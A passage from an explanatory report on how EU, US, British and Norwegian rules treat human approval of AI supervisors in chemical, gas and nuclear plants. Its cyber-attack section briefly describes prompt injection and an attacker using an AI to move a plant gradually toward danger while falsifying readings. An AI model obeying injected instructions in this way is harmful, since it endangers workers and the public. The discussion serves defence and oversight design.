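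The rules for advisory systems are less clear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes a tool that warns grid operators of likely outages as not high-risk, partly because the tool does not act and a false warning does not cause an outage. It also classes a tool that finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check as not high-risk, but it classes a tool that finds anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures, as high-risk. One product could fit both anomaly-detection descriptions.

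The Commission also assumes that operators will not act on false warnings. AutoCAMS participants often acted on a wrong diagnosis, so an advisory system can cause harm through the person it advises. A supplier might call a product advisory to avoid the high-risk rules, but the Commission would consider the supplier's instructions, contracts and marketing together. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted a high-risk use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

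### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require the people overseeing an AI system to approve each action. Its last paragraph does require confirmation when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The user generally may not act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The article has no equivalent rule for gas networks or pressure vessels.

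All three designs could therefore comply. Under recommend-and-confirm, the operator can refuse an action. Under act-unless-vetoed or autonomous response, the operator would need to see clearly what the AI was doing and be able to intervene. The oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. In the gas-vessel example, the six valves move one after another, so an operator could halt the sequence partway. If an action took one second, nobody could intervene in time, and people would have to oversee the system by setting limits beforehand and reviewing its actions afterwards.

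The stop function needs careful design. An operator who halted the AI after three of the six valves had moved might leave the plant unsafe, with gas flowing into the vessel or liquid trapped between closed valves. The supplier would need to provide a fallback, such as a fixed sequence that finishes the isolation or a trip that works with the AI off.

A formal approval step might also fail to meet the standard. If operators approve everything within seconds because they have no evidence to check, it is hard to argue that they oversee the system effectively. No court has settled this point, but the standard's wording gives a regulator grounds to ask both whether the check exists and how well it works.

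Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who has to phone a manager before overriding the AI might not have enough authority.

### Later dates and separate rules for machinery

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

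Systems that suppliers sell before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that has sold one unit by then can keep selling the same design. A controller with fixed software could stay exempt for years. A language-model supervisor might lose its exemption much sooner if its supplier replaced the model every few months, although regulators would have to decide whether each replacement was a significant change. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

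The rules for pressure equipment may also change before they take effect. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where existing product law gives at least the same protection as the AI Act. In those cases, it can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14.

Compressors, pumps and turbines generally count as machinery, which the Omnibus moved out of the AI Act's main requirements. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will contain the AI rules for these products. The Commission must add requirements to it that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, expects that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

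Under the Machinery Regulation, a control system that learns must not make the machine act beyond its defined task, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Like Article 14, these rules require human control over the machine but not human approval of each action.

The European Union's new machinery requirements must reflect a list of AI Act provisions that includes Article 14 but not Article 26. As a result, if an AI system is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, the plant that uses it may have no specific duty to appoint trained overseers. General workplace safety law would still apply, but it is less precise about AI.

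### United States: firm advice and older duties

The clearest official preference for human approval is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, including ones in Britain, Germany and Australia. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

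In voluntary guidance, the agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but do not call for prohibiting it. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies cite latency as one reason to involve a person. Their concern appears to be that AI may not meet the strict timing that control equipment needs, particularly if it runs in the cloud. In the acetone-plant trials, some configurations took several minutes per decision. Asking an operator to approve a decision that is already late adds more delay, so the more useful advice is to have conventional automation or manual control ready to take over.

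According to the guidance, companies typically run smaller predictive models close to the equipment and run language models on business networks, with data exported from the plant. Letting a language model change setpoints in an emergency would depart from both this practice and the agencies' advice.

The binding rules for chemical plants are older and do not mention AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) process safety management standard applies to sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires a company to analyse the hazards of its process, including human factors, and to review most changes to technology, equipment or procedures before making them. Adding an AI supervisor would almost certainly count as such a change.

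The standard also requires written procedures that state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. A company therefore could not hand emergency shutdown over to an AI system and leave nobody responsible. An operator does not have to approve every shutdown, however, because plants under the same standard have automatic trips. Rules for US gas pipelines similarly require companies to define a controller's responsibilities in an emergency.

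### Nuclear operators

Under long-standing US licence conditions in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may manipulate a nuclear reactor's controls. The rules define controls as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its nuclear chain reaction. Other equipment that may affect either, which could include some feedwater and steam valves, may be operated only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls.

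An operator can consent to a controller's actions without approving each valve movement. Operators already put ordinary controllers into automatic mode and let them make many small adjustments. They might in principle consent to a learned controller in the same way, by authorising it to work within set limits. The NRC might not accept that for a controller whose rule nobody can read, and the company would have to make the case.

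The rules are stricter when a fault is so unusual that the approved procedures do not work. In an emergency, a company may depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect the public and sees no adequate alternative within them. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. An AI system could recommend the departure but not authorise it.

By contrast, the NRC's design criteria require a reactor's protection system to start automatically when the plant goes outside acceptable limits. The rules therefore require automatic action for foreseen dangers and human approval for unforeseen departures.

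These rules may be changing. A presidential order in May 2025 required the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations. The deadline was November 2026, so anyone planning an autonomous system would need to check the current wording. In 2024, the NRC had already proposed lighter licensing for operators of some advanced reactors whose safety would not depend on human action, but these reactors would still have required operators.

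Regulators have become more willing to discuss AI. Bye describes a session at the NRC's annual conference in March 2026 on the idea that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". He still expects normal industrial plants to need some kind of human oversight.

### Britain and Norway

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. Major-hazard sites must also take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and be able to show the regulator that they have done so. These duties don't specify whether a person or a machine should act.

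HSE's published approach to AI follows from this. HSE expects companies to assess the risk of any AI that affects health and safety and to put suitable controls in place, including against cyber attacks. A company could therefore justify autonomous response if it showed that waiting for an operator was more dangerous. It could also get into trouble with HSE for keeping an approval step that its own analysis had shown to be harmful.

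Nuclear sites have more specific duties. Under a standard condition of every British nuclear site licence, suitably qualified and experienced people must control and supervise any operation that may affect safety. This again requires supervision but not approval of each step. ONR's 30-minute guidance, described earlier, is a reason not to require approval early in an emergency. But ONR wrote it for conventional safety systems that companies have already shown to be reliable, so it does not establish that a language model could take their place.

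In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the UK, the US and Canada jointly published principles for AI in nuclear plants. The principles take account of how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed. An AI that drafts maintenance plans would need much less scrutiny than one that operates valves. The principles are guidance and do not change the three countries' rules.

In Norway, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) regulates safety in the offshore oil and gas industry and at some onshore plants. Most of its rules set out what a safety function must achieve and leave the choice of technology to the company. The emergency shutdown system must work independently of other systems and go to a safe condition if a fault could stop it working. People in the control room must be able to bring the facility to a safe condition without relying on programmable equipment.

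That last requirement lets people start a shutdown, while Article 14 lets them stop an AI. Both powers matter in an emergency because the AI could fail to act when a shutdown is needed or start one that is unnecessary.

The EU has marked the AI Act as relevant to the European Economic Area, which includes Norway. The Act's duties reach Norwegian companies through the EEA agreement and Norwegian law. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not include offshore wells, so the rules of Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, are likely to matter more for most offshore emergencies.

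### Why companies still choose approval

If the law often allows autonomous response, companies must have other reasons for requiring human approval. The most important is probably the burden of proof. In Britain, a company prosecuted for failing to do what was reasonably practicable has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A nuclear operator has to satisfy its regulator before making a significant change. Bye argues that the required level of safety should stay the same whatever technology a plant uses.

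An approval step makes this proof look easier, because the company can claim that the operator provides the protection and the AI only helps. As described earlier, analysts accept much weaker evidence for operators than for AI. But if the operator relies on the AI's diagnosis, the company also needs evidence of how often operators catch the AI's mistakes.

Accountability is a separate reason. CISA and its partners state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. After an accident, investigators and the public will want to know who made the decision, and an AI system cannot answer to a court or lose a licence.

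This argument supports having a responsible person, but that person does not have to approve each action. Nobody approves a trip when it fires, but engineers choose its limit in advance, managers authorise it, and both can answer for those choices later. A company could do the same for an AI system by naming the people who set its limits, tested it and allowed it to act. Koelemij also asks for clear ownership of decisions that AI supports, and defined routes for escalating them.

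Operators may also be treated unfairly if accountability depends on who clicked to approve an action. Suppose an AI spends several minutes analyzing thousands of readings and makes a faulty recommendation, which an operator has 30 seconds to judge. The operator's approval will be on record, even though the operator had little chance to find the error. A fair investigation would look at what evidence was on the screen and how much time the design allowed.

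### Who would be liable

A human approval step gives companies only limited protection from legal claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that suppliers put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone, a third party's contributing mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. An injured neighbour could therefore claim against an AI manufacturer even if a plant operator had approved the AI's action. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so contracts and national law would determine who paid for a damaged compressor.

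Under the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's duties, according to the European Commission. A plant owner that connected a general-purpose language model to its shutdown valves could therefore have to produce the technical documentation and show that the system complied.

The original developer would normally have to give the plant information about the model's limits and technical access. But under the Omnibus, it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The plant could then be responsible for proving the safety of a model it did not build and could not fully inspect. Limiting the model to giving advice might avoid this, though the Commission's examples for electricity grids show that it does not guarantee it.

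### Cyber attacks and unfamiliar faults

An AI that can move valves also gives an attacker a way to move them. CISA lists as risks manipulated data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. CISA recommends sending data out of the plant network without leaving a permanent way back in. This suits an AI that advises, because a person can carry out the advice on a separate system. An AI that acts needs a route for its commands that the company has to protect.

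Human approval helps against some attacks but not others. An operator would probably refuse a sudden command to close every cooling valve. However, Koelemij warns that an attacker could make an AI move the plant gradually towards danger through changes that each look reasonable. An operator who approved the changes one at a time could miss the pattern, as the checking program did in the run that drained the stripper. If the attacker had also falsified the pressure readings, the false readings on the operator's screen would make the bad recommendation look right.

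The site therefore needs information and protection that the attacker cannot reach through the AI. CISA suggests training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear in the plant. An independent trip would still act if the attacker had deceived both the AI and the operator, provided its own sensors were reading correctly.

Bye concludes that people must stay in the loop, mainly because of unfamiliar faults. He expects that some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong. Operators can notice a smell, phone a colleague or know about equipment missing from the electronic records, as the sensing lines were at Merrimack Valley.

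But this argument depends on having enough time, because an operator with 30 seconds is unlikely to phone anyone. It is a good reason to involve people early, while the plant is still drifting, and to let them order a safe shutdown, but a weaker reason to make a shutdown wait for their approval once the plant is close to the limit.

### When approval adds only delay

Critics can object that a nominal check slows an emergency response without making it safer. The AutoCAMS results and the earlier break-even example give this objection some support.

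Regulators do not rely on human approval where danger develops very quickly, which is a good answer to the objection that waiting for approval takes too long. The objection is stronger in the interval before a trip (an automatic safety shutdown), when official guidance favours a human in the loop but fixed logic may not cover the fault.

CISA argues that human involvement catches errors and keeps operators trained for emergencies. It also acknowledges that people can rely too much on AI and lose manual skills, and recommends training to prevent this. The slight loss of manual skill in AutoCAMS suggests that approving recommendations may not provide enough practice by itself.

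Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Given the AutoCAMS results, a warning alone would be a weak way to meet this requirement. Simulator training with deliberately wrong recommendations would be more convincing.

The rules and guidance described here set no minimum share of AI errors that operators must catch and no maximum delay that human approval may add. A regulator could ask a company to measure both in simulator tests with the plant's own crews. If operators caught few errors and the delay caused many correct responses to fail, the company would have to improve the approval step or justify keeping it.

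Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. He wants designers to plan the operator's role from the start of a project instead of adding it at the end. He also suggests that full autonomy could become acceptable first where the worst accident would harm few people, such as at a remote underground plant or on the moon. A refinery beside a town would be among the hardest places to justify it.
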